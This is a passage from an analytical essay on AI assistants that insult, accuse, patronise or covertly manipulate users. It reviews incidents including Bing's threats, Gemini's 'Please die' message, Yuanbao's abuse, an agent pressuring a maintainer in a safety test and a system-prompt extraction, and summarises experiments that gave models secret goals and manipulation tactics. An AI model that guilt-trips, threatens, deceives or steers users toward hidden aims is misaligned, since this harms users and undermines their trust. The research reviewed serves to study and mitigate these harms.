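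Refusing to back down doesn't show whether a model has good grounds. Gemini's drop was small, but Gemini 3 was also the model that wouldn't accept the date. If a man insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the assistant can keep answering "It's Canberra" and add that the Australian parliament's website will confirm it. If he sends a page that seems to show otherwise, the assistant should read it and explain what the page gets wrong. It would need separate evidence to say "You must have faked that" or "You're confused", and the second responds to his claim by attacking his memory.

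### Replies that help people check

A reply that supports checking names its sources, points out the weakest part of its argument and suggests who else to ask. The saver's assistant could add this to its recommendation:

> The bank's page should give the closing date and the rules on early withdrawal, which I haven't seen. The weakest part of my advice is the six months' spending, because I'm guessing how steady your job is. Your brother may know more about that than I do. You could also ask MoneyHelper, which is free and government-backed.

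This tells her which page to open and what to look for on it. Naming the weakest point saves her from checking everything, and it gives her brother a specific question to answer. The people it suggests don't get their information from the assistant. Another chatbot is a less independent second opinion, because it may have learned the same mistake.

An interface can also help people when the assistant doesn't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels that identified the model's manipulative tactics and explained their purpose. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less toward the model's aim than those of people who saw no labels.

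Twelve people tried an early version of the interface. They used the short tags beneath individual messages but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic so far, and they found the amount of information overwhelming. One person said the model had seemed to be pushing them, "but I didn't know how", and that the tags made it more apparent. A source or a doubt is therefore more likely to help if it appears next to the claim it concerns.

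The labels had an advantage most products wouldn't have, because the researchers had given the model its hidden aim and knew what to look for. The main experiment also didn't test whether similar labels would put people off good advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative model.

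## Insults, accusations and condescension

When an assistant answers a correct objection with "You're confused", it has stopped arguing about the evidence and started lowering the user's standing. Giving in can then feel like the quickest way to get that standing back. Of all the forms, this one is closest to bullying among people. The saver with £20,000 could get her usual recommendation like this:

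> Keep six months' spending where it is and put the rest in the bond. I've explained this twice, and a child could follow it. You aren't really asking, you just want me to say you were right. I know money can feel scary, so take a breath. Then apologise for wasting my time, or I'll end this conversation.

| Form | Words in the reply | When something similar would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | "a child could follow it" | Her sums are wrong, and the assistant criticises the sums |
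| Accusation of bad faith | "You aren't really asking" | She has given evidence of another purpose, such as getting into someone else's account |
| Condescension | "take a breath" | She has said that she is panicking |
| Demand for an apology | "apologise for wasting my time" | Hardly ever, since the assistant has no free time to lose |
| Threat | "or I'll end this conversation" | She has been abusive, and she can stop without accepting the advice |

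The accusation is harder to answer than the insult, because she can show that she understands the bond by explaining it, but she can't prove that her question was sincere. The apology would also make it awkward to raise the doubt again, since she would have agreed that raising it was an offence.

### Bing Chat and the wrong year

In February 2023 Microsoft let testers try a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. One tester asked it where the new Avatar film was showing. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces much of the conversation, which the tester had posted on Reddit. The chatbot answered that the film wasn't out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. It first gave the current date correctly, as 12 February 2023, but changed the year to 2022 when the tester pointed out the contradiction.

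The user's phone showed 2023, and Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. Gemini 3 later refused to accept the date in a similar way, but Bing went on to criticize the user. It said they were wasting its time, called them "unreasonable and stubborn", and told them, "You have not been a good user." When the user protested that they had meant well, Bing answered that they had shown it only bad intentions. At one point the user, apparently through a typo, offered reasons to believe that it was 2022, and Bing refused to consider them even though they supported its own claim.

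Bing finished by saying that the user could admit being wrong and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Otherwise it would end the chat itself. Two buttons appeared below, one of which read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior". Neither let the user repeat that it was 2023. The buttons probably appeared because Bing's standing instructions, which several testers had extracted, told it always to suggest the user's next message.

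Willison thought the screenshots were genuine because they matched other testers' experiences and the poster's account looked ordinary, but he couldn't prove it. Fortune (2023) also described the exchange, but it relied on a tweet, so its article is not independent confirmation. Reports of similar experiences from named people are better evidence. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot might insult a user's looks or threaten their reputation. It had called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history", according to B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot*.

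Bing had some basis for accusing a student named Marvin von Hagen of hacking. He had obtained its secret instructions by pretending to be a developer at OpenAI, and had then published them. When he asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, it made the accusation and warned him not to try again, "or I will report you to the authorities". The threat was empty if the instructions he had extracted were accurate, because they limited Bing's actions to the chat box.

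### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on chats

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, gave two reasons for replies in "a style we didn't intend". Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The first fits O'Brien's long conversation, but neither fits the Avatar exchange very well. Willison reproduced only highlights of that exchange. In them, Bing was already complaining about wasted time by the user's eighth message, and the user had written nothing ruder than "you are wrong".

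Microsoft first capped use at 50 chat turns a day. It later described a limit of six turns per conversation and a setting that let users choose a more precise or creative tone. A six-turn limit would have ended the Avatar conversation at about the point where Bing blamed the phone, after it had got the year wrong but before the accusations started. The limit therefore shortened quarrels but didn't make Bing better at admitting mistakes. Bing also began to decline many questions by politely saying it preferred not to continue, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). This may have frustrated people, but Bing could decline this way without blaming the user or asking for an apology.

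Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among about a million tester previews. He was counting only the cases that had come to light, which would not include testers who simply gave up. At least one complaint was visible more than two months before the launch. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, links to a November 2022 thread on Microsoft's own forum in which a user in India reported that a Bing chatbot had called him "either ignorant or stubborn" and rejected his feedback. The thread doesn't prove that anyone responsible for the product read the complaint.

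### How an insult can work without a punishment

The pressure on the Avatar user came from the insults themselves, since Bing could do almost nothing else to them. It threatened to end the conversation, but the conversation was no longer useful and the user could start another at once. Most people dislike being called stubborn or dishonest, even by a stranger whose opinion they don't respect. Each insult penalized the user's last message and warned them to expect another if they typed "2023" again. The apology button gave them a way to stop the insults.

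Robert Nozick's question about baselines applies here too. Bing introduced its three options with "If you want to help me", as though it were offering peace. Politeness would have been an improvement on its previous few messages. But a search engine ought to be polite to someone who asks about a film, and by that standard Bing was threatening to keep mistreating the user until they gave way. This has the structure of coercion, though in a weak form, because the user could still find a cinema in other ways.

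Like nagging, an insult used this way can work without changing anyone's mind. For example, someone can press the apology button and still be certain that it is 2023.

The Avatar user went from "you are wrong" to "how can i help you believe me" in four messages. They may have been enjoying themselves, since they posted the screenshots under a title praising Bing's customer service. Someone less sure of the facts could have backed down in the same way and meant it.

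### A message with nothing to concede

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. After a series of ordinary answers, it sent him a paragraph that began "This is for you, human", called him "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." CBS News published the full text in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

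The reply attacked Reddy's worth and was crueller than anything in the Avatar conversation. It also differed in that Reddy hadn't disagreed with Gemini and could not have ended the abuse by accepting advice. If the reply's last words affected a reader, the harm could be far worse than a bad investment.

Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one violated its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The message itself was easy to understand, so "non-sensical" fits only how it related to the homework. Information Age's *‘Please die’: Google’s AI abuses grad student* reports that a spokesperson called it an apparently isolated incident and said Google was disabling further sharing of the conversation. Some people online suspected that Reddy had provoked the reply with a hidden prompt. He denied it, and Google did not answer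 CBS's questions about whether this was possible.

Developers have not eliminated open hostility since then. In January 2026 users of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, posted screenshots and recordings in which it called them "jerk" or told them to "get lost" when they asked it to modify code. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that Tencent apologised and blamed a rare malfunction that the users had not caused. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, and The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026) found no earlier reports of it insulting anyone.

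The next report came within weeks. According to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), a man in Xi'an asked for a New Year picture and then for several changes. The picture he got had an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. Tencent attributed this to abnormal output in conversations with many turns, much as Microsoft had three years before. In both Yuanbao incidents, the user was asking for changes. "Can't you fix it yourself?", another of the January phrases, could make a user reluctant to ask for more, whatever the cause of the output.

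### Whether users can just close the window

The Avatar user could close Bing and look up the film elsewhere. For most adults with a casual question, that is a good reason not to call an exchange like this bullying.

A chatbot's messages can still upset someone after they close the window. Reddy said the message scared him "for more than a day". O'Brien told NPR that he was "deeply unsettled" even though he knew Bing couldn't think or feel. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, lost a night's sleep after Bing said it loved him and told him that he didn't really love his spouse. Three accounts, two of them from journalists with an interest in a good story, can't show how most people react, but they do show that people who understand the technology can still be upset by it.

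Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. Someone attached to a companion app may have nobody else to talk to after it insults them, and the app is where they would normally turn for comfort. Hiniker and colleagues' participant felt bad just replacing a message, and leaving would presumably be harder.

At work, the employer may decide whether employees use an assistant, which gives the assistant some of the company's power over them. Suppose a firm handles expenses through an assistant, and the assistant tells an employee that his taxi receipt "looks like another attempt to cheat". He can close the window, but he has to open it again to get his money back. If his manager can read the conversation, the accusation may also affect him outside it.

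A 13-year-old whose school sets homework on a chatbot is in a similar position, but has less experience to help her dismiss "You're obviously not trying". She may also not tell a teacher, because she would have to show the rest of the chat. Reddy was an adult, and his sister, who was with him, said he was lucky to have her support.

The objection also assumes that the target started the conversation with the AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately disabled some safety filters, and it found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

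### Telling people to calm down

Condescension means treating someone as less capable or composed than they have shown themselves to be. It is much milder than Bing's accusations and probably much more common, since OpenAI has acknowledged a version of it in ChatGPT's most-used model.

Users had complained on Reddit that ChatGPT answered requests for information with reminders to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. Some felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. These complaints don't show how often the phrases appeared, but on 3 March 2026 OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". OpenAI said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

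OpenAI illustrated the change with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". The older model began by telling the user that they weren't broken. The newer one begins by saying that many people struggle with dating there, which is an improvement, but it later adds "You might not be the problem" and, near the end, "Not a personal failure". It also lists what the user tends to want from relationships. ChatGPT may have had grounds for that list, because it also mentions the user's coming move to New York, which isn't in the question. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the update, yet much of the unrequested reassurance remains. The company said it was continuing to monitor feedback on tone.

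A needless "take a breath" is usually just irritating, but it becomes pressure when it replaces the answer to an objection. If a saver writes, "You still haven't told me the penalty for early withdrawal," and the assistant replies, "It sounds like you're spiralling," it has treated a gap in its own advice as a sign of her distress. The reply is rude, and it is also hard to dispute, because an angry response will seem to confirm the diagnosis.

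Some users are frightened. Someone who writes "I'm having a panic attack, what do I do?" is asking for help calming down, and breathing slowly may be part of a good answer. A message in capitals with four question marks is harder to interpret, since the writer could be terrified, in a hurry, or used to typing in capitals. The assistant should answer the question first, and can then ask once whether the writer is all right, which lets them describe their own feelings.

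### When the user just dislikes the answer

A plain correction can also feel patronising, as it might to the man who wanted antibiotics for his cold. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts a price by 20 per cent, raises it by 20 per cent, and says it is back to the original price. The assistant replies, "It isn't. £100 less 20 per cent is £80, and adding 20 per cent of that gives £96." This reply is only about the price. If the assistant said, "Percentages can feel overwhelming, so let's go slowly," it would be implying that he was overwhelmed, though he has given no sign of it.

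An assistant can also patronise someone while agreeing with him. If he had got a sum right, it would be insulting to tell him "Well done for working that out all by yourself!" But an explanation isn't condescending merely because it is too simple. A nurse who asks about a drug may get an answer written for the general public, because the assistant doesn't know she is a nurse. Once she mentions it, the assistant should leave out basics such as what a milligram is.

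If the shopkeeper objects to the assistant's tone, the assistant should remove any remark about him. It can also shorten the explanation, but the price is still £96.

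## What tests show about frequency and effect

Researchers who test for these tactics separately measure propensity, which is how often a model uses a given tactic, and efficacy, which is how much the model's messages change what people believe or do. Suppose one assistant tries to make 20 of every 100 savers feel guilty about not buying a bond, and none of the 20 buys it. Another cites an invented study to two of every 100, and both buy it. The first tactic is ten times as common but has no effect. Similarly, in De Freitas's study of farewells, the most common tactic kept people in the conversation for less than half as long as a rarer one.

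Researchers can measure how often assistants use these tactics by counting them in enough transcripts. To measure the tactics' effect, they need human participants and a comparison group, because people also change their minds after reading a leaflet or just thinking for ten minutes.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both frequency and effect in nine experiments with 10,101 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country they ran one experiment on public policy, one on investment and one on nutritional supplements. Google had already published some of the results on effect in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the developer's description of a new model and its test results.

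Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They might say how far they supported live facial recognition by the police, how they would split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two sleeping tablets they preferred. The researchers had invented the funds and the tablets. They then put people at random into one of three groups:

- The control group used no AI and turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one option.
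- The covert-goal group talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had secret instructions to promote one option, and also an instruction not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The told-to-manipulate group talked to the same model, which had a secret goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, people gave their opinion again. Depending on the experiment, they could also sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers presented these offers as real and explained the deception at the end.

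The results are odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, among people who started on the opposite side from the model, 327 changed sides and 175 did not in the group whose model was told to manipulate, odds of 1.87. In the control group, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. The share of people who changed sides rose from 35 to 65 per cent, so a ratio of 3.4 doesn't mean that 3.4 times as many people changed sides.

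Each table cell lists the told-to-manipulate group first, then the covert-goal group. Brackets mark results that did not differ significantly from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Moved at least halfway from their first view to its extreme | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
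| Gave up or staked money | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

The AI was clearly more persuasive than the cards in finance, less so in public policy, and barely so in health. In one health result, the covert-goal model did worse than the cards. The health cards may have been unusually hard to beat. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they changed more minds than the other cards. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

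A comparison with cards can't show how much of the change was due to manipulation. A chat lasts longer than a set of cards and answers the person's own questions, so an assistant that argued openly and fairly might also have had a larger effect than the cards. None of the nine experiments included such an assistant.

The two AI groups in the policy experiments are a better comparison. The model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 8.8 per cent of its replies when it had only a covert goal, and in 30.3 per cent when the researchers told it to manipulate. Yet the extra tactics made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. For example, 175 of 1,193 people in the told-to-manipulate group donated money, compared with 174 of 1,192 in the covert-goal group.

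Across all three subjects, nine of the twelve comparisons between these groups showed no significant difference. The tactics may still add a little, since the told-to-manipulate group had the higher odds ratio in eleven comparisons and tied in the twelfth. The three significant differences were in finance and health, where the researchers didn't count tactics because they had checked their LLM judge only on policy conversations.

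Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to sign, pay or ask for an adviser, but fewer became much surer of their views. Researchers therefore also need to measure belief and behaviour separately, and a result from one country may not hold in another.

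### What the 8.8 per cent counts

The eight tactics are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. The list leaves out flattery, false authority and plain insults, so a reply that claimed a medical degree and praised the user's rare insight could be counted as free of manipulation.

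The figure is also a share of replies, and a conversation contains several. If each reply independently had an 8.8 per cent chance of containing a tactic, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. At 30.3 per cent, the share would be 84 per cent. The true shares are probably lower, because tactics tend to cluster in the same conversations.

Neither figure measures how often people meet these tactics in everyday use, because ordinary assistants are not secretly instructed to change a user's mind about school taxes. The closest result comes from a separate test in which Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the user. When they asked the assistant only to help this user reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained one of the tactics. Casting doubt on other sources was relatively common among these replies, though some may have been fair warnings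 about a weak source.

Even the 1.9 per cent figure may overstate the rate with real users. With simulated users, the model given a covert goal used tactics in 22.3 per cent of its replies and the model told to manipulate did so in 64.5 per cent, both more than double the rates with real people. The topics were also political, which may invite more blame and alarm than a question about a recipe. Researchers need samples of real conversations to find out how often tactics appear in daily life.

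### A secret goal compared with a neutral assistant

Sabour and colleagues used a neutral assistant for comparison, which the DeepMind experiments lacked. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each case had four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. People rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

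The neutral version of GPT-4o was meant to help people. A manipulative version had a secret goal of steering them toward one of the harmful options, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

| Assistant | Purchases: switched to harmful | Purchases: switched to good | Emotional problems: switched to harmful | Emotional problems: switched to good |
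|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Secret goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The researchers express these differences as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions and is conventionally considered small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. Compared with the neutral assistant, both manipulative versions had effects between 0.64 and 0.68 on switches to a harmful option. The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates for purchases, 62.3 per cent for the assistant with the secret goal and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one. Those rates would give an h of about 0.54, whereas the rates in the table fit the reported 0.68.

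The list of tactics again had almost no effect on people's choices, with differences of at most 0.06 between the two manipulative versions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, but even the version without the list had detailed instructions. These awarded it 100 points for the chosen harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. It was also given the participant's personality traits and told to consider the weaknesses associated with them. An operator who told a shopping assistant to favour the operator's own brand would be giving it much less information and guidance.

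Participants spent no money and chose unnamed products for an imaginary user, so they may have had little reason to resist advice about a tracker they would never own. The experiment is good evidence that a manipulative assistant can reverse the benefit of a helpful one, but the percentages may not apply to people shopping for themselves.

### From single prompts to whole conversations

Some tests use no human participants, which makes it easier to compare many models. An early one was *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, attempts to keep the user talking, and bias toward the developer's own products. LLM judges found the behaviours in 48 per cent of replies on average, with rates from 30 to 61 per cent among 14 models. These rates are for prompts that invite the behaviour. Each test ended after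 one reply, so it could not show what a model does when the user says no.

Later tests use longer conversations. ChatbotManip, for example, covers eight tactics in four everyday settings, and Shen and colleagues report its finding that manipulation often appears even under seemingly harmless instructions. CogManip is broader, with 15 tactics and 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, public issues, purchases and life plans. Each scenario describes the user's weaknesses and gives the assistant a secret goal.

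Yue and colleagues ran every scenario with 13 models. GPT-4o played the user and the tested model played the assistant for four turns. Before each reply, the tested model wrote its strategy in a passage the user couldn't see. GPT-4o then read both the strategies and the replies, scored each tactic from 0 to 10, and rated the user's resistance from 0 to 1.

The four most manipulative models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. Each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine models, usually by a large margin. These four were also among the five tested models with the best general ratings from human users. The fifth was GPT-5.4, which had the second-best general rating.

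That exception could mean that OpenAI's training prevented the behaviour, as Yue and colleagues suggest. It could also partly reflect the scoring, because GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest strategies of all 13 models and so gave the judge the least text to score. Length can't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest strategies and wasn't in the top four. GPT-5.4 also barely changed when the researchers varied its instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.2 changed much more. DeepSeek's average score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points when they told it to respect the user's autonomy, and rose by 0.36 when they gave it extra goals, such as making the user dependent.

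### What a secret goal does to the scores

CogManip calls the model "a dialogue-guiding AI" in its instructions, gives it a target it must not mention, and lists the user's vulnerabilities. The scores therefore show what a model does when an operator asks it to secretly steer a vulnerable person, which a real operator could do. They don't show how often a model manipulates people without being asked, even though CogManip describes part of DeepSeek's behaviour as spontaneous.

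Because the judge read the model's strategy, it could also count a balanced reply as manipulation. One of the three most frequent tactics, "strategic sandbagging", means having a clear goal in the written reasoning while sounding neutral in the reply. Another, "tactical deception", has a similar definition. The model had instructions to pursue such a goal, write about it, and not mention it to the user. A user who saw only the replies might have found nothing wrong with some of them.

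The judge's instructions also pushed the scores up. The judge was told that one extra sympathetic sentence could be manipulation, and that it should look for as many tactics as possible in each turn and not "give 0 lightly". This affects comparisons between models less than it affects the totals, because the same strict judge scored every model.

Across all 13,000 conversations, even this judge found no outright denial of facts and no doubling down (sticking to an error after the user has pointed it out). Yue and colleagues think that safety training penalises open confrontation, so models turn to subtler methods. If the conversations were typical, finding no cases in 13,000 would put the true rate of each behaviour below about one in 4,000.

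These conversations probably weren't typical in this respect. A model can double down only after the user has caught it in an error, which may seldom happen in four turns about a career choice. Contradicting the user is also a poor way to pursue a secret goal that depends on the user's trust. Bing's argument about the year and Gemini 3's refusal to accept the date both began with an ordinary mistake, and nobody had given either model a goal that required contradicting the user. A test for this behaviour would have to include errors and users who correct them.

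### Results for each tactic

The table combines results for each tactic from three studies. The two columns on simulated users come from Yue and colleagues, and the column on real participants comes from Akbulut and colleagues. The last column comes from Sabour and colleagues, who counted how often the assistant with a list of tactics used each one. A dash means the researchers don't single out a result for that tactic.

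| Tactic | Simulated users: correlation with resistance | Simulated users: change in resistance per extra point | Real participants: change in belief or behaviour | Share of replies: purchases / emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (scored as "emotional blackmail" with simulated users) | −0.81 | −0.061 | Less | 2.4% / 5.1% |
| Fear | – | – | Less | – |
| Making the user dependent | −0.73 | −0.033 | – | – |
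| Conceding a small point to win a bigger one | −0.65 | −0.120 | – | – |
| Fake authority | −0.61 | −0.126 | – | – |
| False urgency | −0.59 | −0.037 | – | 3.0% / 0.3% |
| Fabricated information | −0.57 | −0.108 | – | 3.9% / 1.9% |
| Blaming the user's outlook or sensitivity | −0.47 | −0.021 | – | – |
| Agreeing with the user's mistakes | −0.47 | −0.043 | – | – |
| Bluffing | −0.41 | −0.041 | – | – |
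| Flattery used to steer | −0.33 | −0.033 | – | – |
| Pretending to share the user's goals | −0.14, not significant | −0.010 | – | – |
| Vagueness | −0.08, not significant | −0.005 | – | – |
| Pretending to be neutral | +0.34 | +0.026 | – | – |
| Denying facts or doubling down | Never appeared | Never appeared | – | – |
| Maligning other people | – | – | More | – |
| Casting doubt on other sources | – | – | More | – |

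The column after the correlations shows how much resistance fell for each one-point rise in a tactic's score. Guilt correlates most strongly with lost resistance, but an extra point of fake authority goes with twice as large a loss as an extra point of guilt. Fake authority scored below 1 on average, though, so a full extra point would be a big increase.

Assistants that could choose their tactics mostly chose pleasant ones. Sabour and colleagues found that the assistants tried to make the user feel good in 29.8 per cent of replies about purchases and 45.8 per cent of replies about emotional problems.

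### Does guilt work or not?

Appeals to guilt were most strongly linked to giving in among simulated users, but were linked to less change among real people. The studies define guilt differently, and one category, emotional blackmail, mixes it with fear by including warnings that a refusal will hurt relatives or waste a team's work. This doesn't explain the contradiction, because real people also changed less when the model appealed to fear.

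Simulated users may give in too easily. In CogManip, the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted its weaknesses. Emotional blackmail targets weaknesses very directly, so part of its success came from those instructions. The judge also scored the tactics and the user's resistance in the same answer, and a judge that has just noted heavy blackmail may well conclude that the user suffered from it.

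The correlation of −0.81 between guilt and resistance also comes from averages. Each of its 65 data points combines 200 conversations in which one model responded to one type of user problem. A pushy model might use guilt, false urgency and invented facts in the same set of conversations, and all three would look effective even if only the invented facts were. The total manipulation score correlates even more strongly with resistance, at −0.89, so the figure for guilt may mostly reflect how pushy the model was overall.

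Another possibility is that models use guilt when a user is already resisting. If they use it only on stubborn users, guilt will be correlated with unchanged minds even if it doesn't make the model less persuasive. Two findings fit this explanation. Emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns of the simulated conversations. And among the participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* who saw labels on manipulative messages, those who pushed back more tended to change their beliefs less.

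The DeepMind experiments provide the best evidence that appeals to guilt don't strongly backfire, even though people resent them. Guilt and fear were among the three most common tactics, and the share of replies with any tactic more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate. If guilt and fear drove people away, the group whose model was told to manipulate should have changed their minds less than the covert-goal group, but they changed at least as much on every policy measure. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so this comparison is more reliable than a correlation. A small backfire is still possible, since other tactics, such as maligning opponents, could have offset it.

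Both of the conflicting results are correlations, and the one from real people is exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The most likely explanation is that simulated users respond more strongly to guilt than real people do, and that models use guilt more on real people who are hard to persuade. Researchers could test this by waiting until participants object, then randomly choosing half of them to receive a reply with an added guilt-laden sentence.

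### How far judges agree

Nearly all the counts of tactics depend on an LLM judge. Akbulut and colleagues first tested theirs on clear examples, where it matched university professors' labels 94.8 per cent of the time. They then tested it on harder examples, mostly replies that an earlier version had flagged. There it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time, and about three in ten of its flags were wrong by those labels.

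They also asked experts to label a few of the hard examples. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the LLM judge, and −0.05 between the experts and the ordinary people. Both figures are so low that they mainly show how little the raters agree about borderline cases, though the team interprets the difference as favouring the judge.

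People disagreed in the other studies too. In Yue and colleagues' study, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 conversations on the 15 tactics. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the LLM judge's mostly stayed between 20 and 40. After adjustment for these differences in how scorers used the scale, human and LLM scores had a correlation of 0.46, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. This is only moderate evidence of consistency, though the researchers call it strong.

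*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* had even less success with an LLM judge. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by a similar statistic called kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49. The LLM's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance. The paper abandoned automatic detection and took its labels from the manipulative model's own plans.

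These problems affect absolute rates more than large differences between rates. If three in ten flags were wrong in the DeepMind policy conversations, the 8.8 per cent rate would fall to about 6 per cent, though tactics the judge missed would raise it again. The gap between 8.8 and 30.3 per cent is too wide for ordinary labelling errors to explain, but a difference of one or two points between two models would mean very little.

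Better detection of manipulation might not help find the conversations that influence people most. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some groups, the model had a secret goal, which could be harmful or good for the user. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, but none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. When they asked language models to predict the change directly, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, and some models consistently guessed too high or too low.

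### Whether users notice

Most people in these experiments did not seem to realise that the assistant was working against them. Sabour and colleagues found that 79 to 87 per cent of participants called the secretly manipulative assistants helpful after talking to them about purchases, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral assistant. For emotional problems, 86 per cent called the assistant with only a secret goal helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the neutral one.

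Some people brought up the possibility that the assistant had ulterior motives, although the researchers never asked about it. In the purchase conversations, 13.2 per cent of those with the secret-goal assistant did so, compared with 28.9 per cent of those whose assistant also had a list of tactics. The list may therefore have made the assistant's motives easier to notice without making it more effective. In the emotional conversations, fewer than one in ten people noticed anything, and the differences between the assistants were not significant.

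Ratings in the DeepMind policy experiments barely changed either. On a five-point scale, people gave the covert-goal model an average of 4.25 for helpfulness and the told-to-manipulate model 4.24. The told-to-manipulate model used three times as many tactics, but people rated it only slightly less balanced, at 3.50 instead of 3.70, although both models were secretly arguing for one side. Akbulut and colleagues didn't ask people to spot particular tactics, so these ratings measure general suspicion at best.

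People are better at recognising manipulation when they have a neutral reply to compare, as Shi and colleagues' participants did, or when the tactic is obvious. In the small pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the model was so blatant that participants often recognised its intent without help, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment. In that experiment, people who saw no labels rated the model 5.0 out of 7 for good intentions, compared with 3.5 among those who saw labels.

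The labels made people much harder to sway, but even those who saw them rarely confronted the model. The researchers sorted 1,927 of these participants' messages and found no resistance in 40.5 per cent. Another 28.4 per cent disputed what the model had said, and 24.0 per cent tried to change how it answered, for example by asking for other options. Only 4.6 per cent questioned its motives or told it to stop manipulating them.

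People who more often argued with the model's claims or expressed disbelief moved less in the direction it pushed. Those who more often accused the model were no less likely to move that way, though their beliefs changed less overall. These links are weak, and the cause may run the other way, since someone who already doubts the advice has more reason to argue. But they suggest that users who can't identify the tactic may still protect themselves by asking whether the claim is true.

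## Where the pressure comes from and who answers for it

An assistant that guilt-trips a user may have learned to do so from human writing, or from training that rewarded whatever users liked at the time. The operator may also have asked for it, openly or through its business aims, or the user may have asked for it herself. Several of these causes can contribute to one reply, and even a user who recognises the guilt trip can rarely tell from the transcript which ones did. The cause matters because it determines who could have prevented the reply.

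### Habits learned from human writing

A language model learns from human writing, which includes quarrels, sales letters and love scenes as well as encyclopedias. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people or existing models write these examples, so a habit could also pass from one model to the next.

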